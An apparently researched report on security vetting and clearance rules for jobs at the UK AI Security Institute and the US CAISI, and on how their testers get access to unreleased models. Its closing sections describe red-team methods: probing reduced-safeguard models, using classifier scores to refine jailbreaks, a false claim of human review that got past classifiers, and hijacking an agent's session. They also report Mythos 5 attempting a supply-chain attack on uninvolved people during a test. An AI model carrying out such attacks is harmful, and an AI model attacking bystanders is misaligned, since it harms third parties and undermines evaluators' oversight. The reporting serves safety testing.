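The route of appeal depends on the decision being challenged. An agency that proposes to reject someone as unsuitable for the competitive service gives them written reasons and 30 days to answer. If the agency then rejects them, they can appeal. Until September 2026 these appeals went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. OPM's *Suitability Action Appeals* (2026) moved them to OPM itself, which expects to resolve them faster. OPM now hears appeals against its own suitability decisions as well as those of other agencies, and its manual rules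 out judicial review. If an agency chooses another candidate instead, that is not a suitability action, and the applicant cannot appeal under these rules.

A person refused a clearance has different rights under Executive Order 12968. The agency must explain the refusal as fully as national security allows and, on request, provide the documents behind it as far as disclosure law allows. The person can bring a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing, appear before an official and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The panel's decision is normally final, though the agency head may decide the case personally. The agency's leadership can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would damage national security by revealing classified information.

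These rights extend to outside applicants with a conditional offer for a cleared job, a group whose position under the British rules is uncertain. But the agency does not have to give them a clearance review if it withdraws the offer for another reason, such as suitability.

A rejected applicant may persuade an appeals panel that officials misjudged a foreign relative or an old debt, but a judge is unlikely to overrule the officials on the same point. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court affirmed the president's constitutional authority over classified information and clearances, which leaves judges with a limited role, as Open Casebook explains.

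## What the job notices require, role by role

The recruitment notices of AISI and CAISI are the best public evidence of which jobs need a clearance. In 2025 and 2026 both institutes advertised some technical jobs with no clearance requirement and others that required clearance at or near the highest level. They differ most in when a candidate needs the clearance. AISI chooses a candidate and then sponsors their vetting, while CAISI reserved its cleared jobs for people who already held a clearance.

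### AISI jobs without a clearance

Most of AISI's technical notices end with the same paragraph on security. New staff must pass the BPSS check, and AISI has a "strong preference" for people who would be eligible for CTC, though candidates do not need to hold it when they apply. AISI promises to mention any higher clearance requirement in the job's notice. In another standard paragraph, AISI invites people of any nationality to apply. Someone who has just moved to Britain may be at a disadvantage but can still apply.

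Two AISI research teams recruited on these terms in 2026. *Misuse Red Team* (deadline 30 September) was for researchers who attack the safeguards of frontier models and build software that automates the attacks. The team shares its findings with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, British officials and other governments. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (closed 7 June) was for the Model Transparency team, which studies models that hide their reasoning or behave differently when they recognise a test.

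Both notices advertise pre-release access to several frontier models. AISI lists this benefit in nearly all its technical notices, so the line alone does not prove that a particular employee will use an unreleased model. The Model Transparency job description is more specific. A researcher might compare reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, from several companies. They might also review a company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, before the company decides whether to release the model. AISI therefore seems willing to give some staff confidential material from developers without requiring a clearance.

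*Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an undated summary on an Effective Altruism job board, describes similar terms for research on the risks of AI agents. AISI preferred people eligible for a clearance but did not require one, and it again offered access to unreleased models.

### AISI jobs that need SC

Three AISI notices from the summer of 2026 required SC clearance. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice was for a software engineer to protect the cloud systems where researchers run their tests. The work included controlling who can log in, managing encryption keys and detecting attacks.

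The same page contains the standard BPSS paragraph lower down. AISI's standard text allows for exceptions, and this job is one of them, so the SC requirement applies. A candidate who read only the BPSS paragraph might think BPSS was enough.

AISI advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* to plan and track the work of a team that measures how well models can hack and work independently. The team's partners include AI companies, the US government and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The manager does not need to be a machine learning researcher but has to discuss technical matters with other parts of government.

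AISI offers to sponsor the SC application for both jobs and says candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The programme manager does not need an existing clearance, though having one is an advantage.

AISI's *Workstream Lead* notice requires SC for all heads of research teams, whether their team studies cyberattacks, the effects of AI on society or any of the institute's other subjects. They must also meet the civil service's nationality rules, and AISI's parent department at the time could not sponsor visas through this campaign. AISI's general offer to hire people of almost any nationality for technical work therefore has exceptions, even for jobs that do not need DV.

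### AISI jobs that need DV

The most demanding British conditions are for work on chemistry and biology. AISI advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a deadline of 6 September 2026, to test specialised models that predict the structure of biological molecules or design new ones. The researcher would check whether laboratory experiments confirm a model's computational results, and whether safeguards can limit its dangerous abilities.

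The successful candidate first needs SC, which usually requires five years of residence in Britain, and then DV, which typically requires around ten. The appointment depends on SC, and employment depends on obtaining and keeping both. This wording suggests a scientist could start work with SC while DV is in progress, then lose the job if officials refuse DV.

AISI's 2025 notice for the same team, *Research Scientist*, required applicants to hold DV or be able to obtain it. AISI told applicants that DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals" and that this overrode its general policy of considering any nationality. The 2026 notice omits this warning and includes the standard invitation to all nationalities, but its application form asks whether the applicant is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. AISI does not explain on the form how it uses the answer.

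### Two years of residence or five

AISI has published two different residence requirements for SC. In 2025 it asked for at least two years in a notice for its Strategic Awareness team, which IT Jobs Watch lists as *Research Scientist*. Another job site, Jobijoba, has a copy of an AISI notice with the same figure. AISI asked for five years in its security, cyber and biology notices from the summer of 2026, but its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still lists two or more years for both CTC and SC, and ten or more for DV.

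Five years is the safer figure for anyone considering an SC job now. It comes from the most recent notices that give a number, and the careers page refers candidates to individual notices for vetting requirements. The careers page is also at least partly out of date, since it still places AISI in DSIT, which AISI left in July 2026. The notices don't explain the higher figure. The word "normally" allows exceptions, as does Cabinet Office policy. For CTC, the 2026 notices give no number, so the two years on the careers page remains the best guide.

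### CAISI's research jobs

CAISI employs only US citizens, according to its careers page, which was updated on 30 September 2026 under the centre's new name, CAISSI. Its notices also share several conditions unrelated to classified information. New employees must be suitable for federal employment, pass a drug test and file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

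For many research jobs, CAISI required no further vetting. One example is NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*. The researcher looks for ways to hijack AI agents, corrupt their training data or bypass their safeguards, and CAISI expects them to run testing exercises with industry researchers. The same was true of the Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in workplaces and other everyday settings. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, requires citizenship but no clearance, and another notice for the team doesn't require a clearance either.

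CAISI also recruited technical staff for its Frontier Assessment team without requiring a clearance. These staff compare American and foreign models and help other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks. The team also works with AI companies to evaluate models before release, according to the careers page.

CAISI also advertised for a researcher to evaluate biological AI models, including those used to design molecules. Applicants had to understand the models' national security implications but did not need a clearance.

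### CAISI's cleared jobs

For two other jobs, CAISI set a very different condition: applicants "must possess a current TS/SCI clearance". *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), open from 3 to 17 February, was for someone to compare models' hacking abilities with the methods of real attackers and brief senior national security officials. *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which appeared on 1 May, was for someone to run tests and coordinate them with other agencies.

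CAISI made the clearance a "selective placement factor", a qualification that applicants for a federal job must have to be eligible. For the cyber job, CAISI therefore cannot choose an excellent hacker without a clearance over a merely competent one who has TS/SCI.

CAISI used direct-hire authority, under which staff send every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official, without ranking them. Applications from people without TS/SCI clearance do not reach that official. NIST has this authority because it faces a "severe shortage of candidates" in the occupations concerned, and the clearance requirement shrinks the pool further.

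CAISI justifies the condition by citing the need for "immediate access to classified intelligence". A new Top Secret clearance usually takes months, and agencies rarely grant interim ones.

Yet NIST does sponsor clearances for some jobs. In June, it posted *Research Security Analyst* (2026), a notice for a job helping to protect the agency's research from security threats. NIST asked the employee to "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance, so applicants without a clearance could compete. The condition for the two CAISI jobs therefore does not follow from a general NIST rule.

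An agency that sponsors candidates for clearance can be short of staff while they wait for it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). At a centre as small as CAISI, even one or two empty posts could hold up a project.

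AISI accepts that delay and the risk that its chosen candidate will fail the vetting. In return, it can consider a university biologist who has never needed a clearance. CAISI gets someone who can read intelligence reports soon after starting, but it has to choose from people another employer has already sponsored for a clearance. Few of them are likely to be experts in both biology and frontier AI.

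### The notices side by side

The table gives the closing date for AISI's notices where one is available. The dates for CAISI's notices on agent security, frontier assessment and biological models are approximate, inferred from their close match in wording to the February cyber notice. "None stated" means the notice contains no clearance condition. The citizenship rule for all CAISI jobs comes from the careers page.

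| Institute | Role or subject | Date | Clearance or check | Must applicants already hold it? | Residence or nationality | Model access advertised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Chemistry and biology researcher | 2025 | DV | No | Largely UK nationals | None mentioned |
| AISI | Model Transparency | 7 June 2026 | BPSS, CTC eligibility preferred | No | Any nationality may apply | Pre-release, plus reasoning traces |
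| AISI | Security engineering | 19 July 2026 | SC | No, AISI sponsors | Normally 5 years in UK | Pre-release |
| AISI | Workstream Lead, any subject | Summer 2026 | SC | No | Civil service nationality rules, no visa sponsorship | None mentioned |
| AISI | Cyber programme manager | 30 August 2026 | SC | No, AISI sponsors | Normally 5 years in UK | Pre-release |
| AISI | Biological models | 6 September 2026 | SC, then DV | No, AISI sponsors SC | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV | Pre-release |
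| AISI | Misuse Red Team | 30 September 2026 | BPSS, CTC eligibility preferred | No | Any nationality may apply | Pre-release |
| CAISI | Applied Systems | December 2025 | None stated | Not applicable | US citizen | None mentioned |
| CAISI | Cyber offence | February 2026 | TS/SCI | Yes | US citizen | Work with AI developers |
| CAISI | Agent Security | About February 2026 | None stated | Not applicable | US citizen | Testing exercises with industry |
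| CAISI | Frontier Assessment | Probably early 2026 | None stated | Not applicable | US citizen | Pre-release, on the careers page only |
| CAISI | Biological AI models | Probably early 2026 | None stated | Not applicable | US citizen | None mentioned |
| CAISI | Chemical and biological lead | May 2026 | TS/SCI | Yes | US citizen | None mentioned |

These notices cover only a sample of the jobs at each institute, and some are copies from commercial job sites. One copy of the notice for CAISI's chemical and biological lead lists a Navy command as the employer, though the text describes a CAISI job. A second copy of the notice from CAISI contains the same clearance condition, so the condition is probably reliable.

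A notice may also omit a requirement that comes up later. AISI's *Expression of Interest* invites cyber specialists and software engineers to register for future jobs in the team that sought the programme manager. It mentions pre-release testing and work with the National Cyber Security Centre, but its only text on vetting is the standard BPSS paragraph. The jobs themselves might still require SC. A CAISI researcher hired through a notice with no clearance condition might also need a clearance for a later project. No CAISI team was hiring at the end of September 2026, and the next notices may set different conditions.

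### What decides the level

The pattern may arise because the institutes set the clearance by the sensitivity of the model. If so, a researcher who handles a powerful unreleased model should need more vetting than one who handles a public model. Alternatively, the level may depend on the subject of the work and the partners involved, because these determine whether the employee will see classified information.

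The sensitivity of the model explains little of the difference in clearance requirements between AISI's jobs. AISI advertises the same pre-release access for jobs that require only BPSS, jobs that require SC and the biologist's job, which requires DV. Some of that wording is standard text, but the transparency researchers' access to reasoning traces is specific to their work. The red team, which looks for ways to make frontier models give dangerous help, also needs only BPSS. In the United States, CAISI recruited without a clearance condition for the Frontier Assessment team, which helps companies evaluate models before release.

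The subject of the work is a better guide to the clearance a job requires. Both TS/SCI jobs at CAISI concern cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and AISI's DV jobs are in chemistry and biology. Governments hold secret intelligence on all these threats. A study of how office workers use AI is much less likely to involve classified material.

CAISI's two biology jobs show that subject alone does not determine the clearance required. Both involve national security evaluations, but only the lead needs TS/SCI. Seniority probably does not explain this, because CAISI offered both jobs at the same two pay grades. The lead coordinates tests with other agencies and represents CAISI in government working groups. The researcher on biological models prepares data, writes software and analyses results with colleagues from several fields. The lead's closer contact with other agencies is the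 most likely reason for the stricter requirement.

However, working with other parts of government does not always require a clearance. AISI's red team reports its findings to officials in Britain and abroad, and CAISI's agent security researchers advise federal agencies on how to use AI safely. In those tasks, staff mostly give information to people outside the institute, whereas CAISI's cyber specialist needs to receive classified intelligence. Most of the notices fit this distinction, although only CAISI states it openly.

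The clearance requirement for AISI's security engineer is harder to explain this way, because the notice does not mention intelligence partners or classified documents. But the engineer helps control the systems that hold AISI's models and data, so a mistake or a betrayal could expose far more than one researcher's test results. The official rules for SC cover people who could do as much damage as someone with regular access to SECRET material. The sensitivity of the models may therefore matter after all for this role.

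Workstream leads probably face this condition because they all belong to AISI's wider leadership team and may have to work with the national security community. A lead who studies the social effects of AI, for example, may have little use for SECRET documents in their own research but would still have these leadership duties.

AISI requires DV for a researcher who tests biological design models, while CAISI advertised a very similar job without a clearance. AISI expects its chemistry and biology team to work more closely with the security services over the next year, which may be why it requires DV for this role. CAISI may instead rely on its cleared lead to read the intelligence and help colleagues design unclassified tests. That would let it recruit a biologist without a clearance, but the biologist might not be able to see the evidence behind some of the tests.

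## Who can join and who is kept out

The four fictional candidates below show how the conditions in the job notices apply to particular people. None has debts, a criminal record or anything to hide, so only nationality, residence and existing clearances matter. The examples assume that jobs like those of 2025 and 2026 open again on the same terms.

### Four candidates

Ananya is an Indian citizen who came to London two years ago to work as a machine-learning researcher. UK AISI could hire her for its Misuse Red Team or Model Transparency team and sponsor her visa. For the BPSS check, she would have to account for the one year of the past three that she spent in India, perhaps with a police certificate. She probably meets UK AISI's preference for candidates who could get CTC clearance, because she has just reached the two years of UK residence it usually expects for that clearance.

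The security engineering job is harder for her to get. AISI's latest notices normally ask for five years of residence for SC, so she must wait three more years unless officials make an exception. DV is about eight years away and may also depend on her citizenship. Her nationality would not stop her from leading a research team, because India belongs to the Commonwealth and she therefore meets the civil service rules that AISI applied to its workstream leads. She would still need SC, and she would need her own right to work because AISI could not sponsor visas in that hiring campaign.

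Tom is British and came home last month after eight years at a software company in California. He meets the nationality requirement, but he was abroad during the years that vetting officers most want to check. He is almost five years short of the usual residence period for SC, which puts him further from it than Ananya. Officials could still clear him if American records satisfied them, and those are probably easier for them to obtain than most countries' records. He can apply for the BPSS jobs in the meantime, though he may not meet the CTC preference yet.

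Rafael, a university researcher in the United States, is a Brazilian citizen and a US permanent resident. CAISI hires only US citizens, so it cannot employ him even in an unclassified job. A limited access authorization would not help because it permits access to classified information but does not make him eligible for employment. He may find it easier to join the British institute, which could sponsor his visa for a BPSS job even if he had never lived in Britain. If he becomes a US citizen, he can immediately apply for CAISI jobs that don't require a clearance. His relatives in Brazil would then matter only if he needed one.

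Dana is an American who finds security flaws in a bank's software and has never held a clearance. CAISI could consider her for its Agent Security or Frontier Assessment teams. It could not consider her for the senior cyber offence job, because that job required a clearance and CAISI did not sponsor one for it. She would first need another agency or a contractor to sponsor her.

All four could apply for AISI's BPSS jobs, but only Dana could apply to CAISI.

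### How many people the rules affect

Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* gives a rough idea of how many AI workers in Britain are foreign. At the 92 organisations that answered the question, non-UK nationals held 27 percent of AI roles, down from 32 percent in 2020, and 17 percent of senior AI roles. The share of organisations with no foreign nationals in AI roles rose from 28 to 38 percent over the same period.

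AISI's rules do not exclude all of that 27 percent. A French engineer who moved to London in 2010, for example, has lived in the UK long enough for DV. Tom has not lived there long enough for SC, although such a survey would count him as a UK national. The survey also covers ordinary commercial work, while AISI recruits from a much more specialised group.

American data on specialists are better, but they record where people studied rather than their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sampled 675 researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe.

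The Chinese share had grown by 2022, when 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations were graduates of Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo, the institute's think tank, says in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that it studies only the top tier because it expects most breakthroughs to come from there. The figures are therefore a better guide to the supply of research scientists than to the supply of software engineers, whom CAISI also needs.

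More recent evidence also shows how much American AI depends on people from abroad. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the United States. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers joining it. All were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

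Half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to Economist data in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The figure is global, and many of those researchers have never left China, so it is better evidence of where expertise is growing than of whom CAISI turns away.

Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in the 2019 sample, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Some have probably become US citizens, so CAISI could now employ them, though close relatives in China could complicate a clearance.

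All these numbers describe the field, not the institutes' applicants. No known figures show how many applicants either institute has refused because of vetting, residence or citizenship. Even a full count of refusals would miss people like Rafael, who would read the citizenship rule on CAISI's careers page and never apply.

### Security and expertise

An evaluator may learn things that a hostile government would value. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards could help someone use it for an attack, and detailed test results might reveal which steps of a weapons procedure the model gets right. If an institute held a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a thief could copy them and run the model without its developer's knowledge.

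The US government has already restricted foreigners' access to some models for security reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Washington Examiner's headline was *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. The order covered users of the models, not government testers, but it would be strange for the department to keep a model from foreign customers while one of its own centres paid a foreign national to look for ways round that model's safeguards.

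Coercion is a separate danger because it can make even an honest and loyal person give away secrets. For example, the security services of an authoritarian state could threaten a researcher's parents.

People can also take knowledge abroad legally. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang cite Yang's career, which involves no espionage, as an example of how closely the American and Chinese research communities are connected. But an institute employee who made the same move would know a good deal about how American companies' models fail, and nondisclosure agreements are hard to enforce against someone living in another country.

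These are good reasons to control who does particular tasks, but weaker reasons to exclude foreigners from an entire institute. CAISI requires citizenship even for testing a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, or for studying how people use AI at work. A foreign employee could steal little of value from either project. But staff at a small centre share offices and computers and may move between projects at short notice, so CAISI might find it hard to enforce a separate rule for each task.

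Citizenship is also an imperfect guide to loyalty. Citizens can be bribed or blackmailed, which is why vetting officers ask them about debts and affairs. Officials can also suspect the wrong people. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of prominent US indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent reported feeling racially profiled by the US government.

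The failed prosecutions suggest that foreign origin by itself is poor evidence against a person, though they do not show that espionage is rare, since some spies are never caught. Researchers who feel under suspicion may also avoid government work even after they become citizens and the formal rule no longer excludes them. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that the United States needs to remain a place where the best AI researchers, including those from China, want to build their careers.

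CAISI's requirement for a current TS/SCI clearance also narrows the field. Most people who hold that clearance got it through the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. They may know how real attackers work, which is useful for testing a model's hacking ability. But a team drawn only from this group might concentrate on the threats their former employers follow and give less thought to others, such as a model that deceives its own developer. It might also be slow to question an intelligence agency's judgement. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them at CAISI.

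AISI recruits more widely and promotes its mix of staff to applicants. On its careers page, which is not neutral evidence, former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving praises its "technical, policy, and civil service experts." Because some jobs require only BPSS checks, AISI can employ people whom a security agency would probably never have hired, but it must keep some of its staff away from part of the work.

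### The Burns case

An American citizen who could pass every check may still not get the job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced Burns within days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

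The Washington Post reported that the administration asked Burns, the new director, to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication about government technology, repeated that account. SAN also gives ties to Anthropic as the reason and says that Burns lasted four days.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a less dramatic account, reporting that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The site originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but later changed the story.

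The two accounts disagree mainly over whether Burns had become director. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News supports the Post, since it describes a director who was "hired and then fired within days". The accounts do not really conflict on the motive. The department official quoted by Mitchell gave no reason for the change, and Mitchell also drew attention to Burns's time at Anthropic.

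Burns's removal was a political decision, not the refusal of a clearance. None of these reports mentions a failed background investigation, and past work for an American AI company would not normally count against someone under the clearance guidelines. Someone refused a clearance can usually ask for the reasons and appeal, but an administration that changes its mind about a director does not have to offer the candidate either. The removal is also no evidence that the government would refuse Burns a clearance for another job.

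Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, also left quickly, resigning in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director while the department looked for a successor. It expected to announce one within weeks but had not done so by November.

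The White House's influence over the centre also seems to date from the spring. According to Reuters, The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross about six months before October to help manage the centre. That would be around the time Burns was removed.

There is no sign that CAISI screens its engineers by former employer. But many people with the skills it needs have worked at Anthropic or a rival, and the case may discourage some of them from applying. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy.

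### Other ways into the work

Ananya's simplest option is to take a BPSS job and wait. After three years she would meet the usual residence period for SC, and AISI could sponsor her if her work required it. As an employee, she could also appeal against a refusal, which she might not be able to do as an outside applicant. Dana could similarly start on CAISI's Agent Security team, but NIST would first have to decide that her own job now involved classified work and then sponsor her.

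An institute can also divide a project so that only some of the team need clearances, as CAISI may do for its biology tests. Suppose a cleared specialist reads secret reports on how a foreign group breaks into power companies' computers. The specialist then designs a practice network with similar, publicly known weaknesses. Engineers without clearances build the network, have the model attack it and score the results. The specialist has to make sure that the network doesn't reveal anything secret from the reports, because otherwise the test itself would be classified and the engineers could not work on it.

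Engineers without clearance cannot check a cleared specialist's reasoning about classified intelligence. If the specialist has misread the intelligence, the engineers may spend months refining a test of the wrong thing. A second cleared reviewer would reduce that risk, if the institute could find one.

Some people join for a limited time on secondment, working for the government while another organisation remains their employer. AISI mentions both secondments and consulting contracts on its careers page. In the United States, Georgetown University continued to pay Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, and the government reimbursed the university monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

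A secondment may suit a professor who does not want to give up a university post. Seconded staff still need security checks, because a visitor who uses the institute's computers can do as much harm as a permanent employee. A secondment can also create a conflict of interest. Buchanan came from a Georgetown research centre that got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. An institute that borrows staff therefore needs to check who funds their usual work, as well as whether they can be trusted with secret information.

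Rafael might do better as a guest researcher. In December 2025, NIST listed guest arrangements and collaborations with non-profits among the ways to work with CAISI. NIST also brings in researchers through universities. For example, George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), a notice from August, advertises a post for a scientist to develop AI that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Candidates must be eligible for a Commerce Department background check to enter NIST's premises. The notice contains no citizenship or clearance condition, but Rafael should confirm this before relying on it. The post is with NIST generally, so it might not involve CAISI's models or tests.

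Contractors can do some of the institutes' work, as Scale did with its chemistry questions. A company may be able to put a foreign researcher on an unclassified project even if CAISI could not hire that person. But on a classified contract, the company's staff need clearances too.

Security clearance already makes it hard for some British companies to use staff hired from abroad. Of the 13 organisations that told Gardiner & Theobald about their problems with recruiting abroad, two named security clearance and six named visas. The sample is very small, but several companies raised the same problem in interviews. They had hired people from overseas and then could not use them on some defence and government projects, often because of residence rules. Gardiner & Theobald recommended that the government review the vetting process and look at how companies could use international staff on public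 sector work.

Research grants involve the least contact with government systems. AISI has funded outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 to support work on keeping advanced AI under control. A grant holder usually stays at their own university or company, which decides whom to employ on the project. The funder has to check the organisation and the proposed work, and may set conditions on how the team handles dangerous results. A researcher with a grant to study public models would not normally need a clearance, but the grant alone would not give them access to an unreleased model.

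## What opens access to unreleased models

An unreleased model belongs to the company that trained it, and a security clearance doesn't give anyone the right to use it. AISI and CAISI get access through voluntary agreements with developers. Because these agreements protect the company's secrets while clearances protect the government's, a tester may need to be covered by an agreement, hold a clearance, do both or do neither, depending on the test.

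### From the company to the tester

Before testing starts, the institute and the company have to agree on who may use the model, where it may run, who keeps the results and what the institute may publish. NIST's announcements about CAISI's agreements do not give that much detail, so outsiders have to infer many of the terms from descriptions of the tests.

The company then decides what kind of access to give. In the simplest arrangement, testers send prompts through an interface and read the answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. The company can also switch off some safeguards, show testers the model's reasoning or give them documents about how it works. Handing over the weights would be the biggest step, since it would give the institute a complete copy of the model.

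The institute has to connect the model to its own test software and control who can log in. A manager then assigns staff to the project. The company might ask for their names or want the right to object to someone, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions this in its public account of the testing.

A company has reason to care about an institute's computers as well as its people, because vetting staff does not prevent a model from misbehaving during a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Such an attack corrupts software or services that the victims rely on.

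### CAISI's agreements

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST planned to work closely with the British institute to give both companies feedback on safety. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

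The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the companies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When the agreements were announced, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That figure seems to include assessments of released models too, so it is unclear how many took place before release.

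Developers frequently provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. With full safeguards, a model that refused every question about pathogens would score close to zero on a test of biological knowledge, even if it could answer them correctly.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests will take place there, but NIST's wording also allows unclassified tests. CAISI probably needs that option, since most of its recent job notices did not require a clearance.

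Testers do not have to work for CAISI. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA)
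- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Their experts develop new tests together and jointly assess risks in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional weapons. Each agency also contributes technical infrastructure.

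The taskforce may help CAISI cope with a shortage of cleared staff. A nuclear scientist at a national laboratory who already has Q access could judge a model's answers on weapons physics without CAISI having to recruit or clear anyone. But a company willing to share a model with a standards agency may be less willing to share it with the NSA. NIST mentions the outside evaluators openly, so the companies presumably know about them, but it does not say whether a company can object to a particular agency or person.

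The White House has a separate framework for voluntary testing, which might add its own conditions. The administration finalised it in August 2026 but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether it required clearances.

### AISI's agreements

AISI's arrangements with developers are also voluntary. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, and in December 2025 the company widened the partnership to include joint research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas among the new terms. The partners plan to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects users' wellbeing and how it may affect the economy.

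DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) outlines the "shared intent" of the two sides. In a note to journalists, DSIT (2025) described the memorandum as voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which allows for a separate contract on confidentiality. Such a contract probably exists, because a company would be unlikely to share an unreleased model based only on a statement of intent, but DSIT does not confirm this in the note.

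OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of safeguards. The companies have an interest in making the cooperation look good, but they are specific about what they shared.

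### What testers receive

In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers received "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. They also received prototypes of new safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI switched off individual protections so testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

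It also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. Without that exemption, a tester who asked hundreds of dangerous questions would probably have been locked out before finding much.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, but it had help that a real attacker would not have had. By the end of the work, anyone developing a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) would have set off many warnings and probably lost their account. AISI's findings are therefore good evidence that the faults existed, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have found them.

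CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, mainly to learn how the system worked in preparation for testing it after release. The team then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Combined with a method for hijacking the agent, these flaws let the team take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

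Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to more protected ones. They could also see the scores from Anthropic's classifiers, programs that check conversations for harmful content. With these scores, testers could tell whether rewording a failed prompt had brought them closer to success, which they couldn't learn from a refusal alone. One attack they found got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text.

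OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning traces of its safety monitors, the models that watch for misuse. UK AISI also advertises access to traces from several companies for its Model Transparency team, which studies the reasoning of the models being tested.

The investigation of Mythos 5 shows why evaluators want this second kind. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. Someone who saw only its actions would have missed that mistake. Xander Davies, one of the investigators, helps lead UK AISI's Misuse Red Team, which recruits at BPSS level, though this does not show what clearance Davies holds.

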